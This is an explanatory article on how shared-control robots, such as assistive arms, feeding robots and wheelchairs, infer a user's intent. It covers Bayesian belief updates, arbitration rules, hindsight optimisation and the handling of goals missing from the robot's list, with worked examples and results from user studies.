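# How robots that share control with people infer intent, and the risks of ignoring variation in human behaviour

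## Shared control and how a robot estimates what a person wants

In shared control, a person and an automatic system both contribute to the motion of one machine. In a car with lane-keeping, the driver turns the wheel while a motor adds a small torque towards the middle of the lane. Some powered wheelchairs steer away from a door frame while the occupant pushes the joystick straight ahead. A robot arm bolted to a wheelchair can line up its gripper with a cup while the user steers the arm towards it.

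The term "shared control" dates from the early 1970s. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, trace it to work on space station operations at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where a computer inferred the task from an operator's inputs and acted accordingly. "Shared autonomy" appeared about twenty years later, around a German space robot experiment called ROTEX. Engineers at the time used the two terms interchangeably, and the review does the same.

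Hagenow and colleagues also found 195 papers from 2020 to 2024, in two robotics journals and one large conference, that built or tested a shared-control system. Assistive robots were the most common use, with 49 papers, followed by general manipulation such as picking and placing (46) and medical robots (35). Navigation had 20 and drones 11. These counts measure research activity and are a poor guide to which machines are in daily use. Their review identifies semi-autonomous driving and car assembly as the areas with some commercial success. Forty-one of the 195 papers had fewer than two participants, the median among the rest was ten, and most experiments lasted under an hour. Studies this small and short cannot show much about how people differ, or how one person's behaviour changes from week to week.

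### Why the robot has to estimate intent

Shared control is needed because some robots have more parts to control than their joysticks have axes. The JACO, a wheelchair-mounted arm made by Kinova, has six joints and a gripper, so its user has seven things to control. Its joystick has three axes: forward and back, left and right, and twist. Users switch between modes, so that the same push of the stick moves the hand in one mode, turns the wrist in another and closes the fingers in a third.

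In *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa (2016) measured how much time people spend switching modes. Six able-bodied volunteers used a similar Kinova arm to dial 911, pour water from a pitcher and unscrew a jar. They spent 17.4% of the time changing modes, while the arm stood still. Over half an hour they made more than 100 switches on average and did not get faster at switching. Three people who used the JACO every day at home said that elementary tasks such as eating took too many movements, and that they often gave up and relied on their caregivers.

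People with more severe impairments can give the robot even less input. Some use a sip-and-puff device, which turns breaths into a few discrete commands. Gopinath and Argall (2020) point out in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* that such sparse input makes the robot's motion jagged, which gives less information about where the person is heading. The robot therefore has less evidence of what these users want, even though they need its help most.

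A robot can fill in the missing motions only if it has some estimate of the person's intent, meaning what the person is trying to achieve. Engineers usually model intent as a goal, a task or a desired motion. The robot could ask the person what they want. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) grant that a user might pick an object and even a grasp on a screen, but they argue that prediction from motion is often faster and lets the user switch to another object in the middle of a reach. Answering one question takes little time, but making tea involves many choices about what to pick up, how to hold it and where to put it, and asking about each would use up much of the time the robot's help had saved.

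### The standard loop

Most systems that estimate intent run the same short loop many times a second.

To estimate what a person wants, a robot starts from a goal set, the list of possible intents it considers. *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics* (Jain and Argall, 2019) considered reaches towards a handful of objects on a table. Designers of early systems often fixed the number of goals in advance. Newer systems build the list from camera images. *GUIDER* (Kenny, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) extracts candidate objects from a depth image and keeps only the places where the gripper could get a hold. When recordings of a real arm were replayed, the estimate fell within the correct set of candidates in all 20 manipulation steps, although a single operator had made the recordings. The list still stays fixed once a round of inference has begun.

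For each goal on the list the robot then needs a model of how a person who wanted it would act. The usual choice is the Boltzmann model, in which a person picks an action with a probability that falls exponentially with its cost:

P(a | s, g) = exp(−β · C(a, s, g)) / Σ exp(−β · C(a′, s, g))

Here a is the person's input, s the current state of the machine, g the goal, and C the cost of that input for someone who wants g. The sum runs over all the inputs a′ the person could have given. If the goal is the cup, a push straight at it has a low cost and a push away from it has a high cost. The parameter β sets how strongly cost affects the choice of input. At β = 0 every input is equally likely whatever the goal, so inputs give no information about the goal. At a high β, the person in the model chooses the lowest-cost input nearly every time.

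*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as widely used in the field, and its own version penalises effort as well as lack of progress. Jain and Argall fitted β to data from a pilot experiment, got 0.045, and used that value for everyone. They left tuning it to each user for later work. Their value can't be interpreted on its own, because β depends on the units of the cost function, which in their case measures the angle between two directions. Some later systems re-estimate β as they run and treat it as model confidence. The robot arm with an unknown task, discussed later, is an example.

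The robot's belief is the set of probabilities that it assigns to the goals, adding up to one. It usually begins with equal probabilities. After each input, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

new belief in g ∝ P(a | s, g) × old belief in g

The robot multiplies each goal's old probability by the likelihood of the latest input under that goal, then rescales the results so they add up to one. It can use other evidence in the same way. In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026) also multiply by a likelihood based on eye-tracker data, since people tend to look at what they are about to pick up.

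From the belief the robot works out an action of its own. It may head for the single most likely goal or for a compromise among several, a choice that the feeding arm turns on. Arbitration, the rule that sets each party's share of control, then combines the two:

command = w × human input + (1 − w) × robot action

If the person uses the joystick to command 10 centimetres a second to the left, the robot's action is 10 centimetres a second forward, and w is 0.7, the hand moves left at 7 centimetres a second and forward at 3. Dragan and Srinivasa introduced this formula as a common description of methods that had looked unrelated, from force fields that push a gripper away from obstacles to robots that take over the last part of a grasp. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) still describes linear blending as the typical method, and *SAPS* (2026) applies it to a vision-language-action model, a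 large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. One version in *SAPS* splits control equally whenever the person touches the joystick, and another bases the robot's share on how closely the directions of the two commands match.

Some systems, such as the racing car, use a safety filter instead of estimating intent. The filter changes a command only when that command would lead towards an unsafe state.

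### Two cups

Suppose a robot arm has one cup to its left and another to its right, and a person can push the joystick left or right. A "left" input is e^β times as likely if the person wants the left cup as it is if they want the right one, and the reverse holds for a "right" input. The robot initially assigns each cup a probability of 0.5 of being the one the person wants.

Three "left" inputs in a row multiply the odds on the left cup by e^(3β). With β = 1, the odds are about 20 to 1, or a belief of 0.95. With β = 0.1 they are 1.35 to 1, and with β = 3 they are about 8,100 to 1. If the third input is "right", it cancels one of the "left" inputs and the odds fall to e^β.

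The table also gives the person's share of control, w, under the rule that Jain and Argall used. They measure the robot's confidence as the difference in probability between the two most likely goals. The robot gives no help when this difference is below 0.3 and takes its maximum share of control, 0.7, when it is above 0.9. Between those points, the values in the table are based on a straight-line increase in the robot's share.

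| β | Belief in left cup after left, left, left | Person's share w | Belief in left cup after left, left, right | Person's share w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.30 |

A deterministic predictor outputs a single goal or path with no measure of how wrong it may be. In all six cases it outputs only "left", so the controller cannot distinguish a probability of 0.52 from one of 0.9999. An uncertainty-aware predictor outputs a distribution, a set or an interval, which the controller uses here to hold back when the two cups are nearly equally likely. Kenny and colleagues describe a general move in research on manipulation from deterministic to uncertainty-aware predictors.

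However, the belief is reliable only if β describes the person's inputs correctly. Suppose the person has a tremor and the correct β is 0.1, but the designer tuned the robot on steady-handed volunteers and set β to 3. After three "left" inputs, the robot's belief is 0.9999 when the evidence supports only 0.57, so its measure of uncertainty is wrong. In the last row of the table, a contrary input from the person does not change the robot's share at all.

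Jain and Argall soften this by adding a fixed probability of 0.1 at every step that the person has switched goals. In the two-cup case with β = 3, the belief in the left cup after left, left, right is then 0.30 instead of 0.95. But steady evidence no longer builds up to near-certainty.

Designers also disagree about how much control the robot should take from the person as its confidence grows. Genua and colleagues weight the operator's input by normalised entropy, a measure of spread that is 1 when all goals are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. In the two-cup case with three "left" inputs, that weight would be 0.98, 0.28 and 0.002 for the three values of β, so at the highest β the operator would have almost no influence. Liu and colleagues keep the person's share between 0.2 and 0.6 while the person is steering, so the robot contributes at least 40% of the command even when its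 estimate of the goal is very uncertain.

### What good and bad estimates are worth

Dragan and Srinivasa tested how a wrong estimate affects shared control. Eight students moved a robot arm through a body-tracking interface to grasp one of two objects. In some trials the researchers told the robot which object was the goal. In others they asked the user to grasp the farther object while the robot predicted the nearer one, so the robot was wrong until the user had moved well towards the farther object. They compared a timid rule, under which the robot never took full control, with an aggressive rule, under which it took over once its confidence passed a threshold. Tasks took 30.1 seconds longer when the prediction was wrong than when it was right, and the average task took about 28 seconds. The aggressive rule did worse than the timid one when the robot was wrong, but on hard tasks with a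 correct prediction it was faster for every user. The researchers calculated that the aggressive rule is better overall only if the robot is wrong in less than 16% of cases, though that figure is rough because the study had only eight participants.

The newest results are much more favourable. In the experiment by Genua and colleagues, 20 people used a game controller to pick items out of a bin with a seven-joint arm. They needed 4.4 seconds per item with the entropy rule, 11.2 with a system that had the goal in advance but helped only near the end of the reach, and 24.7 with one that weighted its help by distance to the objects. The estimated probability of one target passed 90% after 2.6 seconds on average. Early help evidently saves time when the estimate is right. The trials are weaker evidence of what happens when the estimate is wrong, since the participants practised beforehand and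 picked three items in an order that the researchers had set.

Some goals are hard for anyone to infer. Jain and Argall had 12 volunteers watch a robot arm replay 30 recorded reaches and name the target as the arm moved. The best algorithm identified the right goal for more of the time than the volunteers did. The volunteers more often said they were unsure, which is frequently the better answer when a robot is assisting someone, because help towards the wrong object can be worse than no help.

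### How people depart from the model

Every version of the loop assumes some nominal behaviour, which is what the robot's model predicts the person will do, such as move straight to a known goal. Behavioural variability means differences from that behaviour, both between people and within one person over time. There are at least six kinds, and they make the robot's estimate less accurate in different ways.

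- Unsteady input. Tremor, fatigue and coarse devices add motion that has nothing to do with the goal. A low β allows for this, at the cost of slower help. The wheelchair case deals with it by predicting a spread of paths.

- Personal habits. Dragan and Srinivasa saw some users move one joint at a time, which produces a path that no shortest-route model would predict. In a computer task that Herlant and colleagues ran, a one-second delay on each change of mode led some people to go around an obstacle where others still took the shorter tunnel through it. Habits are regular, so a robot can learn them, but an average over many users hides them. The joystick mapping that measures its own error for each user takes this up, with conformal prediction, a way of sizing prediction sets from past errors.

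- A change of mind. Participants in the study by Herlant and colleagues sometimes decided in mid-motion to grab an object somewhere else. Evidence for the old goal then counts against the new one. When Jain and Argall asked people to switch targets on purpose, an older method that weighed the whole path so far was often wrong with high probability. The powered leg faces a close relative of this problem when its wearer passes from one kind of step to another.

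- An obstacle that the robot cannot see. A person who steps around a puddle is still going to the same place, but to a robot without the puddle in its map the detour looks like evidence for another destination. The drone near a walking person shows this.

- A goal that the robot does not know. Beliefs must add up to one over the goal set, so if the person wants something that is not on the list, the probability goes to whatever on the list fits least badly. Entropy gives no protection, since it measures only how the belief spreads over the listed goals and can be close to zero while all of them are wrong. The robot arm with an unknown task is built around this failure, and the 2018 Tempe crash shows it on a public road.

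- A reaction to the robot itself. The Boltzmann model treats the input as a sign of the goal alone, but people also respond to what the machine is doing. Dragan and Srinivasa saw users push hard against an arm that had set off for the wrong object. Correct help distorts the input too. Liu and colleagues paused a simulated reach halfway, with two goals close together, and asked 20 people which one the robot had inferred. Under standard assistance they were right in 54% of trials, barely better than guessing. When the robot exaggerated its path so as to make its target plain, they were right in at least 96% and steered less. How hard someone pushes the stick therefore depends partly on what that person can tell about the robot's estimate, a problem that returns with the operator who reacts to help.

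## A feeding arm that helps before it knows the goal

People who cannot lift a fork can use a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a bite of food, and the arm can take over part of the reach once it has estimated which bite they want. Most systems do this in two stages, an approach called predict-then-act. The robot updates its estimate of how likely each goal is, and starts helping only when one is likely enough. This works when the goals are few and far apart. But the bites on a plate are close together, so for much of the reach the person's inputs fit several of them about equally well.

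Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, proposed a controller that helps from the start of the reach, while the goal is still unknown. They tested it on grasping, and a 2017 follow-up with 23 participants extended it to feeding. In the feeding experiment, a predict-then-act system helped only 31% of the time on average, and its confidence took an average of 29.4 seconds to first reach the threshold for helping. A meal takes dozens of bites, so an arm that leaves someone to steer unaided for half a minute before each one is of little benefit.

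### Helping with several goals at once

The alternative is to choose the motion with the lowest expected cost over all the goals, weighting each goal by its current probability. In the earlier example, the two cups could be 30 centimetres in front of the robot's hand, one 10 centimetres left of centre and the other 10 centimetres right, each with a 0.5 probability of being the goal. A predict-then-act system would do nothing here, although some motions would bring the hand closer to both cups.

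| The robot moves the hand 1 cm | Closer to left cup by (cm) | Closer to right cup by (cm) | Average (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight forward | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Straight at the left cup | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Sideways to the left | 0.30 | −0.33 | −0.01 |

Moving straight forward has the best average and commits the robot to neither cup. This advantage disappears as the hand comes level with the cups. With a cup 10 centimetres away on each side, moving a centimetre left brings the hand a centimetre closer to one cup and a centimetre farther from the other, so the robot adds nothing until the person pushes the stick. If that push raises the estimated probability of the left cup to 0.75, moving a centimetre left has an expected gain of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 centimetres. The robot's pull therefore grows in proportion to the difference between the two probabilities. The controller helps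 at full strength unless the goals conflict, in which case it behaves like ordinary confidence-based blending.

Javdani and colleagues turned this idea into a controller by describing shared control as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making in which part of the situation is hidden. The robot can measure where its hand is, but it has to infer the person's goal from their joystick inputs. The model of the person is close to the Boltzmann model described earlier, with a cost that covers the rest of the reach as well as the current input. The robot's own cost function is the sum of a penalty for being far from the goal and the squared difference between the robot's command and the person's, so overriding the person increases the cost.

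The best action is the one that minimises the total expected cost until the task is done. Computing it exactly is generally intractable, because the robot would have to plan for every belief it might hold after every possible sequence of inputs. Hindsight optimisation is a shortcut. It assumes that the goal will become known after the next step, which lets the robot solve the problem for each goal separately and average the answers:

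Q(b, a, u) = Σ b(g) · Q_g(x, a, u)

Here x is the position of the arm, a the robot's action, u the person's input and b(g) the belief in goal g. Q_g is the cost-to-go for that goal, which is the total cost from now to the end if the robot takes action a and then acts as well as possible for someone who wants g. The robot looks for an action that makes the sum over the goal set small. The table above shows this calculation with distance in place of cost-to-go.

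In the experiments, Javdani and colleagues computed Q_g as if the person would let go of the joystick and the robot would finish the job alone. This is a strange assumption for shared control, but it lets the robot plan without predicting what the person will do next. Errors in its model of the person can then affect it only through its belief about the goal.

The method also allows for one kind of variation in human behaviour, the different ways people pick up the same object. In one of the paper's illustrations, a ball has 16 possible grasps. The robot plans its help using the best grasp from its current position, but predicts the goal using a soft minimum, which lets every grasp contribute. A person reaching round to the far side of the ball therefore still counts as reaching for the ball.

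### When the robot counts its own motion as evidence

Helping early can distort the robot's estimate of the person's goal. Many prediction methods save computation by looking only at where the hand started and where it is now. That is harmless when only the person moves the hand, but in shared control the robot moves it too. If the robot treats its own motion as evidence of what the person wants, it becomes more confident in the goal it had already guessed.

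Suppose nobody touches the joystick. The robot starts out slightly favouring the left cup and carries the hand 15 centimetres straight towards it. For someone who wanted the right cup, that would be a detour of almost 5 centimetres. With β set to 1 per centimetre of detour, the odds on the left cup rise to more than 140 to 1, a belief of over 0.99, although the person has given no input.

Javdani and colleagues avoid this feedback loop by updating the arm's belief about the goal only from the person's inputs. When the person gives no input, the arm still moves to the place with the lowest expected cost, but the probabilities it assigns to the goals don't change.

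Gopinath and Argall argue that old inputs should also count for less over time. In their method, the goal probabilities drift back towards equal when the person stops steering, at a rate the designer sets. In 500 simulated trials, it identified the right goal 87% of the time, the same as the usual Bayesian update, compared with 59% for a method that scores the whole path so far. However, their rule treats the robot hand's nearness to an object as evidence that the person wants it, so the estimate partly reflects the robot's own motion. The robot can influence even a rule that counts only the person's inputs, because people react to its help.

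### Why two safe commands can make an unsafe one

The robotics researcher Peter Trautman raised a different objection, to the blending formula rather than the belief. Suppose a jug stands between the hand and the cup. The person steers round it to the left, moving diagonally at 10 centimetres a second, and the robot plans a mirror-image route to the right. Either command is safe on its own. With w = 0.5, the leftward and rightward parts cancel, and the hand moves straight at the jug at 7 centimetres a second.

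The safe commands fall into two separate groups, so averaging one command from each can produce an unsafe one. A better estimate of intent does not help, because the two groups lead along different routes to the same cup, and the robot may already be certain of the goal and right about it.

One remedy is to evaluate the command that the arm will carry out instead of the two commands that go into it. A controller that minimises expected cost can do this if its cost function includes collisions. The 2015 arm's cost function covered only distance to the grasps and deviation from the person's command, and Javdani and colleagues mention collision avoidance as a likely improvement. Their controller also follows the local slope of the averaged cost, which is an average of the slopes for the individual goals, so two goals with routes on opposite sides of the jug could still produce a motion towards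 it.

### Faster, but not better liked

Ten people tried both the hedging controller and a blending system. All had experience in robotics, but none had used either system. They picked up a canteen, a block and a cup, using one joystick to move the hand across the table, another to raise and lower it, and a button to close the fingers. The blending system was based on Dragan and Srinivasa's work and used the same predictor as the hedging controller. It measured confidence by how close the hand was to the nearest grasp, so it gave no help at the start of a reach.

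People grasped the objects faster with the hedging controller (p = 0.006) and gave less joystick input (p = 0.021). Each system had two failed grasps, too few to show a difference in reliability. Part of the speed gain probably came from when the help began. A blending system with a confidence measure based on probability might have started helping earlier and done better.

The participants nevertheless leaned towards blending. They rated how much they would like to use each system on a seven-point scale, giving blending an average of 4.9 and hedging 4.1. When they compared the two directly, on a scale from 1 for blending to 7 for hedging, the average was 2.9. Neither result was statistically significant with so few people. But the participants also felt more in control with blending, though they recognised that hedging was quicker. One complained that the hedging arm seemed to have a mind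 of its own. These responses surprised Javdani and colleagues, since earlier studies had found that people were happy to give up some control for speed.

The recordings suggest why opinions split. One participant who preferred hedging let the arm move mostly on its own and pushed the stick only to correct its choice of object. This person gave no input along one axis in any of the three trials, because all the objects lay in the same direction and the arm went that way unprompted. Another participant, who preferred blending, sometimes pushed against the hedging arm. The researchers calculated how the arm would have moved if it had known the goal from the start, and this person's inputs opposed that motion too, so the disagreement was about how to reach the object. An estimate of uncertainty over goals cannot capture such a disagreement, and Javdani and colleagues propose learning a separate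 cost function for each user.

More recent evidence shows that people can like an assistant that infers their goals during the task. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) treats shared autonomy as a particle filter, which represents a belief as a set of sampled guesses and reweights them as evidence arrives. Eleven of 12 users preferred this assistant to direct control and to the rival assistants, and the twelfth preferred direct control. Users said that one rival, CASPER, which uses a vision-language model to infer intent, kept interrupting them with the wrong goal. They said that SAPS, the blending system mentioned earlier, often resisted their inputs, and eight of the 12 ranked it last. The grasping participant who pushed against the arm also had trouble with resistance, which suggests that people object more to help that opposes what they are doing than to early help.

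### Getting clearer evidence from the person

The hindsight method assumes that the person has one fixed goal and that this goal is on the robot's list, which is false for the robot arm asked to do a task it does not know. The method also assumes that people steer as though the robot were not helping, but at least one user in the grasping study changed strategy to exploit the help. Javdani and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

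Another limitation of the approximation is that the robot never moves just to find out what the person wants, since such a motion has no value if the goal will be known after the next step anyway. Javdani and colleagues consider this an advantage because a robot that kept testing its user would be frustrating, and they expect the person's steady inputs to reveal the goal. That expectation is reasonable for someone with two good joysticks, but less so for someone who operates a single switch.

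Gopinath and Argall get more information from limited input by choosing the control mode for the person. If two cups are side by side ahead of the hand, a person in forward-and-back mode will push forward whichever cup they want, so the robot's estimated probability for each cup stays at 0.5. In left-and-right mode, the first push indicates which cup they want. The person still steers towards their own goal, and the robot makes no exploratory motions.

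To find the most informative mode, their algorithm simulates a push in both directions along every axis and looks at the belief that would result. It scores each axis as follows:

D = ½ · (Γ · Λ · Ω) + ½ · Υ

Γ is the highest probability of any goal after a short push, Λ is the sum of the differences in probability between all pairs of goals, and Ω is the difference in probability between the two most likely goals. Υ measures how quickly the probabilities would keep separating if the push continued. The algorithm adds the scores of the axes in each mode and switches to the mode with the highest total.

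Eight people tried this on a six-jointed arm, using a two-axis joystick and a head array. The head array is a set of three switches in a headrest that moves the arm along one axis at a time. In one task, people reached for one of five objects. In the other, they emptied a cup into one of two containers and then put it down in one of two places. They could change modes themselves or press a button to have the algorithm choose the mode. With the head array, the algorithm reduced the number of button presses. With the joystick, people changed modes manually less often, but the presses needed to request help offset that reduction.

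Tasks took about as long with the algorithm as without it. People succeeded in 148 of 160 trials with the algorithm available (92.5%) and in 94 of 96 without it (97.9%), and all but one of the failures came in the pouring task. The robot's average share of control rose only from 0.25 to 0.27, a difference within the noise, perhaps partly because participants often asked for an informative mode and then switched out of it without giving a single command. Gopinath and Argall suspect that participants did not understand how their inputs helped the robot. The algorithm also needed 2 to 2.5 seconds to choose a mode, and half the participants did not find the system user-friendly.

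The objects can also be moved. Tung, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees*, search for table layouts in which a person's early motion distinguishes the goals. They model the person as pushing straight towards the goal, with random noise added to each input. For each pair of a true goal and a wrong one, they compute a margin, the logarithm of the ratio of the true goal's probability to the wrong goal's. The robot ranks the true goal first if the margin is positive for every wrong goal.

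Because of the noise, the margin varies from one reach to the next. Tung and colleagues approximate it as a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, and define the slack of a layout as

s = m − z · √v

where z depends on how often the designer will accept a mistake. For an overall error rate of 5% and three objects, each of the two wrong goals gets an allowance of 2.5%, and z is 1.96. With eight objects there are seven wrong goals to guard against, and z rises to about 2.45. The search looks for the layout whose worst slack, over all pairs of goals, is as large as possible. If even the worst slack is positive, the robot ranks the true goal first at least 95% of the time.

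This guarantee holds only if the person has a fixed goal from a known list and follows a straight path with well-behaved noise, so it does not cover someone who moves one joint at a time or goes round an obstacle. It also concerns only which goal gets the highest probability. β multiplies both m and √v, so it cannot change whether the slack is positive, and the guarantee does not show whether a belief of 0.9 is right nine times out of ten.

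Tung and colleagues compared optimised layouts with random ones in six simulated scenes. In the five easier scenes, which had two to five objects to choose from, the robot identified the goal in every trial with the optimised layout and in 88% to 100% of trials with random ones. For the hardest scene, which had eight objects, the paper reports conflicting figures for both accuracy and speed. The optimised layout raises accuracy from 25% to 54% in the table of results, but from 67% to 97% in the text. The guarantee did not apply to the best layout for that scene because its slack was negative.

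The approach is attractive for a feeding arm because a carer could arrange the plate once and the person could then eat from it with an unmodified joystick. Finding a layout took about 6 to 15 minutes of computing per scene. The optimised layouts may be less convenient, however, because they break up the groups people tend to make, such as teas in one place and fruit in another. Items grouped this way are hard for the robot to tell apart. Tung and colleagues have shown the system working on a real arm, including in a feeding task with fruit and brownies, but have not yet tested whether people find such tables harder to use.

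### Learning the belief and the help together

In all of these systems, a designer decides how the robot should turn its belief into help. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) presents BRACE, a system that learns this step. BRACE computes a belief with a Boltzmann model, using the angle and strength of each input. A neural network then takes the whole belief and the positions of the goals and nearby obstacles, and outputs the robot's share of control, 1 − w. A separate expert controller supplies the robot's action. Training by trial and error in simulation uses the same reward signal to adjust both the network and the part that computes the belief.

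Farhadi and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the robot's best share of control falls as uncertainty about the goal rises. Hindsight optimisation moves the arm forward at once even when the two cups are equally likely, but this doesn't contradict the proof, which assumes that extra help is worth more for the true goal than it is on average over all the goals. A forward move towards two cups side by side is worth the same for both, so the assumption fails and uncertainty is no reason to help less. Once the hand is between the cups, help towards the wrong one does harm, and both approaches reduce the robot's contribution.

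In the main user study, 12 people steered a cursor past obstacles to a target with a game controller. They also used two learned assistants from earlier work: DQN, which has no explicit model of goals, and IDA, which intervenes only when it rates its own action as better than the person's. In another condition, they set the robot's share of control by hand.

| Condition | Success | Average time (s) |
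|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 72.1% | 8.44 |
| Share set by hand | 86.8% | 4.50 |
| DQN | 89.8% | 5.62 |
| IDA | 92.5% | 5.07 |
| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.30 |

BRACE's share of control averaged 0.28 at the start of a movement and rose to 0.74 as the goal became clear. The least skilled participants benefited too, and satisfaction was high, although a few people preferred to steer without help. Farhadi and colleagues attribute much of the satisfaction to the display, which highlighted the inferred goal and showed how much help the system was giving. Participants in the 2015 grasping study had no such display and received no explanation of either system.

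The evidence for robot arms comes from simulation. In a task with three similar-looking bins and a simulated user, BRACE placed a cube in the right bin 86% of the time, compared with 74% for DQN and 68% for IDA. When the researchers degraded BRACE's expert controller until it succeeded in only 63% of trials by itself, the combined system still succeeded in 90.5%. The user study did not compare BRACE with hindsight optimisation, so it remains unclear whether learning how much control the robot should take works better than choosing motions that serve several goals.

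The clearest support for joint training comes from a comparison by Farhadi and colleagues. When they froze the belief module after its initial training on 1,968 labelled cursor movements, the system succeeded in 81.5% of trials. Letting the reward signal keep adjusting the module for 30 more episodes raised success to 94.9% and cut the average time from 4.13 to 3.08 seconds. During development, they had noticed that a belief could match the data well and still make the controller act at the wrong moments, for example by backing off in a narrow passage where the person needed help.

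The training that produces this gain also makes the belief harder to interpret as a measure of uncertainty. One term in the training still rewards correct predictions of the goal, but the other shifts probability to wherever it improves control. A belief of 0.9 therefore need not mean that the person wants that goal nine times out of ten, and an engineer who wanted to use the number to decide when the arm should stop would have to check it against new data.

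## A robot arm asked to do a task it does not know

The feeding arm can work out which bite a person wants only if that bite is on its list. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021), Zurek, Bobu and colleagues studied what happens when the goal is missing. A person steers a simulated robot arm to a place or uses it to pour a cup, and neither goal is in the arm's set. A standard shared-control system still picks the listed goal that best fits the person's inputs, even if the fit is poor, and pulls the arm towards it.

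*Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 18 people used a physical robot arm to grasp an object by reaching between two others in front of it. The robot's list of possible targets contained only the two in front, and the robot could supply up to 80% of the command. People did significantly worse with this help than when they steered alone. They rated their frustration at 5.3 out of 7 with help and 1.6 without it, and nobody preferred the assistance. One participant thought the task was impossible because the arm was "stuck in an infinite loop" between the two wrong objects.

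Belsare and colleagues designed the task to be easy by hand and hard for this system, so the size of the effect is not typical, but the cause is common. Their robot's confidence score depended mostly on how close the hand was to a listed object, and the hand was always close to one of the two objects when it was in the gap between them. A belief computed with Bayes' rule can go wrong even without such a score.

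### Why the belief looks confident

Suppose the robot's list again contains a left cup and a right cup, but the person wants a bowl that is not on it. With β set to 1, a motion is e^(−Δ) times as likely as the best motion to a goal, where Δ is its extra cost. If the person's motion has an extra cost of 8 for the left cup and 12 for the right cup, its relative likelihood is e^(−8), or about 1 in 3,000, for the left cup and e^(−12), or about 1 in 160,000, for the right.

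Neither cup explains the motion. But the robot's probabilities must add up to one, so it divides each likelihood by their sum:

belief in left cup = e^(−8) / (e^(−8) + e^(−12)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4)) ≈ 0.98

The division removes the information that both likelihoods were tiny. A predict-then-act system with a threshold of 0.9 would now start helping to move the arm towards the left cup. A deterministic predictor would have picked the left cup too, so using probabilities provides no protection here.

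*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes the general problem. Methods that track uncertainty work out which hypothesis is most likely to be right, but not whether any of them is. In one example, a person pushes a robot arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table. The robot's list of things people might care about does not include height above the table, so it interprets the push as evidence for some other preference.

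### Estimating β for each goal

Bobu and colleagues solve this by estimating β from the person's input instead of fixing it in advance. They call the estimate situational confidence, and the method builds on 2018 work on predicting pedestrians, covered in the drone case. A high β will fit if the person is heading for a listed goal, because their motion should be close to the best one for that goal. If their goal is missing from the list, only a low β will fit, whichever listed goal the robot considers.

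Zurek and colleagues use a closed-form estimate that is quick enough to compute while the arm moves. It starts from the Boltzmann model applied to a whole motion instead of a single input, so the sum in the model runs over every motion the person could have made. If the cost rises roughly quadratically around the best motion, that sum can be worked out directly, and the likelihood becomes

P(motion | g, β) ∝ β^(n/2) · exp(−β · Δ_g)

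Here n is the number of independent values that describe the motion so far, such as two per time step for a hand moving across a table. Δ_g is the extra cost for goal g. For an unfinished motion, it equals the cost so far plus the cost of the best way to finish, minus the cost of the best complete motion from the start.

The first factor increases with β, because a high β concentrates the probability on motions close to the best one. The second factor decreases with β, because a high β makes detours unlikely. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives the value that fits best:

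n / (2β) − Δ_g = 0, so β_g = n / (2 · Δ_g)

The robot computes this separately for each goal. It then takes the β of the most likely goal and sets the person's share of control to

w = min(1, 1/β)

The table compares the person who wants the bowl with one who wants the left cup and moves almost straight towards it. Four numbers describe each motion (n = 4).

| What the person wants | Extra cost, left cup | Extra cost, right cup | Belief in left cup (β fixed at 1) | Estimated β, left cup | Estimated β, right cup | Person's share w |
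|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left cup | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.98 | 4.0 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Bowl, not on the list | 8 | 12 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

The robot's belief is the same in both rows because the extra costs differ by 4 in each, but the estimates of β differ by a factor of 16. When the person wants the left cup, the robot supplies three quarters of the command. When they want the bowl, β is below 1 for both cups, so the person keeps full control and the robot can conclude that the goal is probably missing from its list.

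Further evidence does not correct the belief. If the person carries on in the same way until the motion is ten times as long, n and both extra costs grow tenfold. The estimates of β stay the same, while the belief in the left cup gets closer to 1. Zurek and colleagues show an example in which the belief in a wrong goal goes to 1 while β stays low.

The robot still needs the belief, because β does not indicate which goal the person wants. Someone who moves straight forward between two cups is close to the best path for both, so both values of β are high even though the goal is unclear. The rule for w also depends on units. If the designer measures cost in centimetres instead of metres, every Δ becomes 100 times as large and every β one hundredth as large. The designer therefore has to scale the costs so that a β of 1 is the point where help should begin.

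### Learning the missing task

Once the robot has handed back control, it can record how the person does the task unaided. It learns the new intent from these demonstrations and adds it to its set of goals. If the robot had kept helping, the recording would include its own pull towards the wrong cup.

For the robot to use the new task in the loop described above, the task needs a cost function like those of the existing goals. The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a cost function that makes the demonstrated motions likely. In its Boltzmann version, training repeatedly lowers the cost of the demonstrated motions and raises the cost of motions that are likely under the current cost function. Training ends when the two kinds of motion no longer differ in any way that the cost function can measure.

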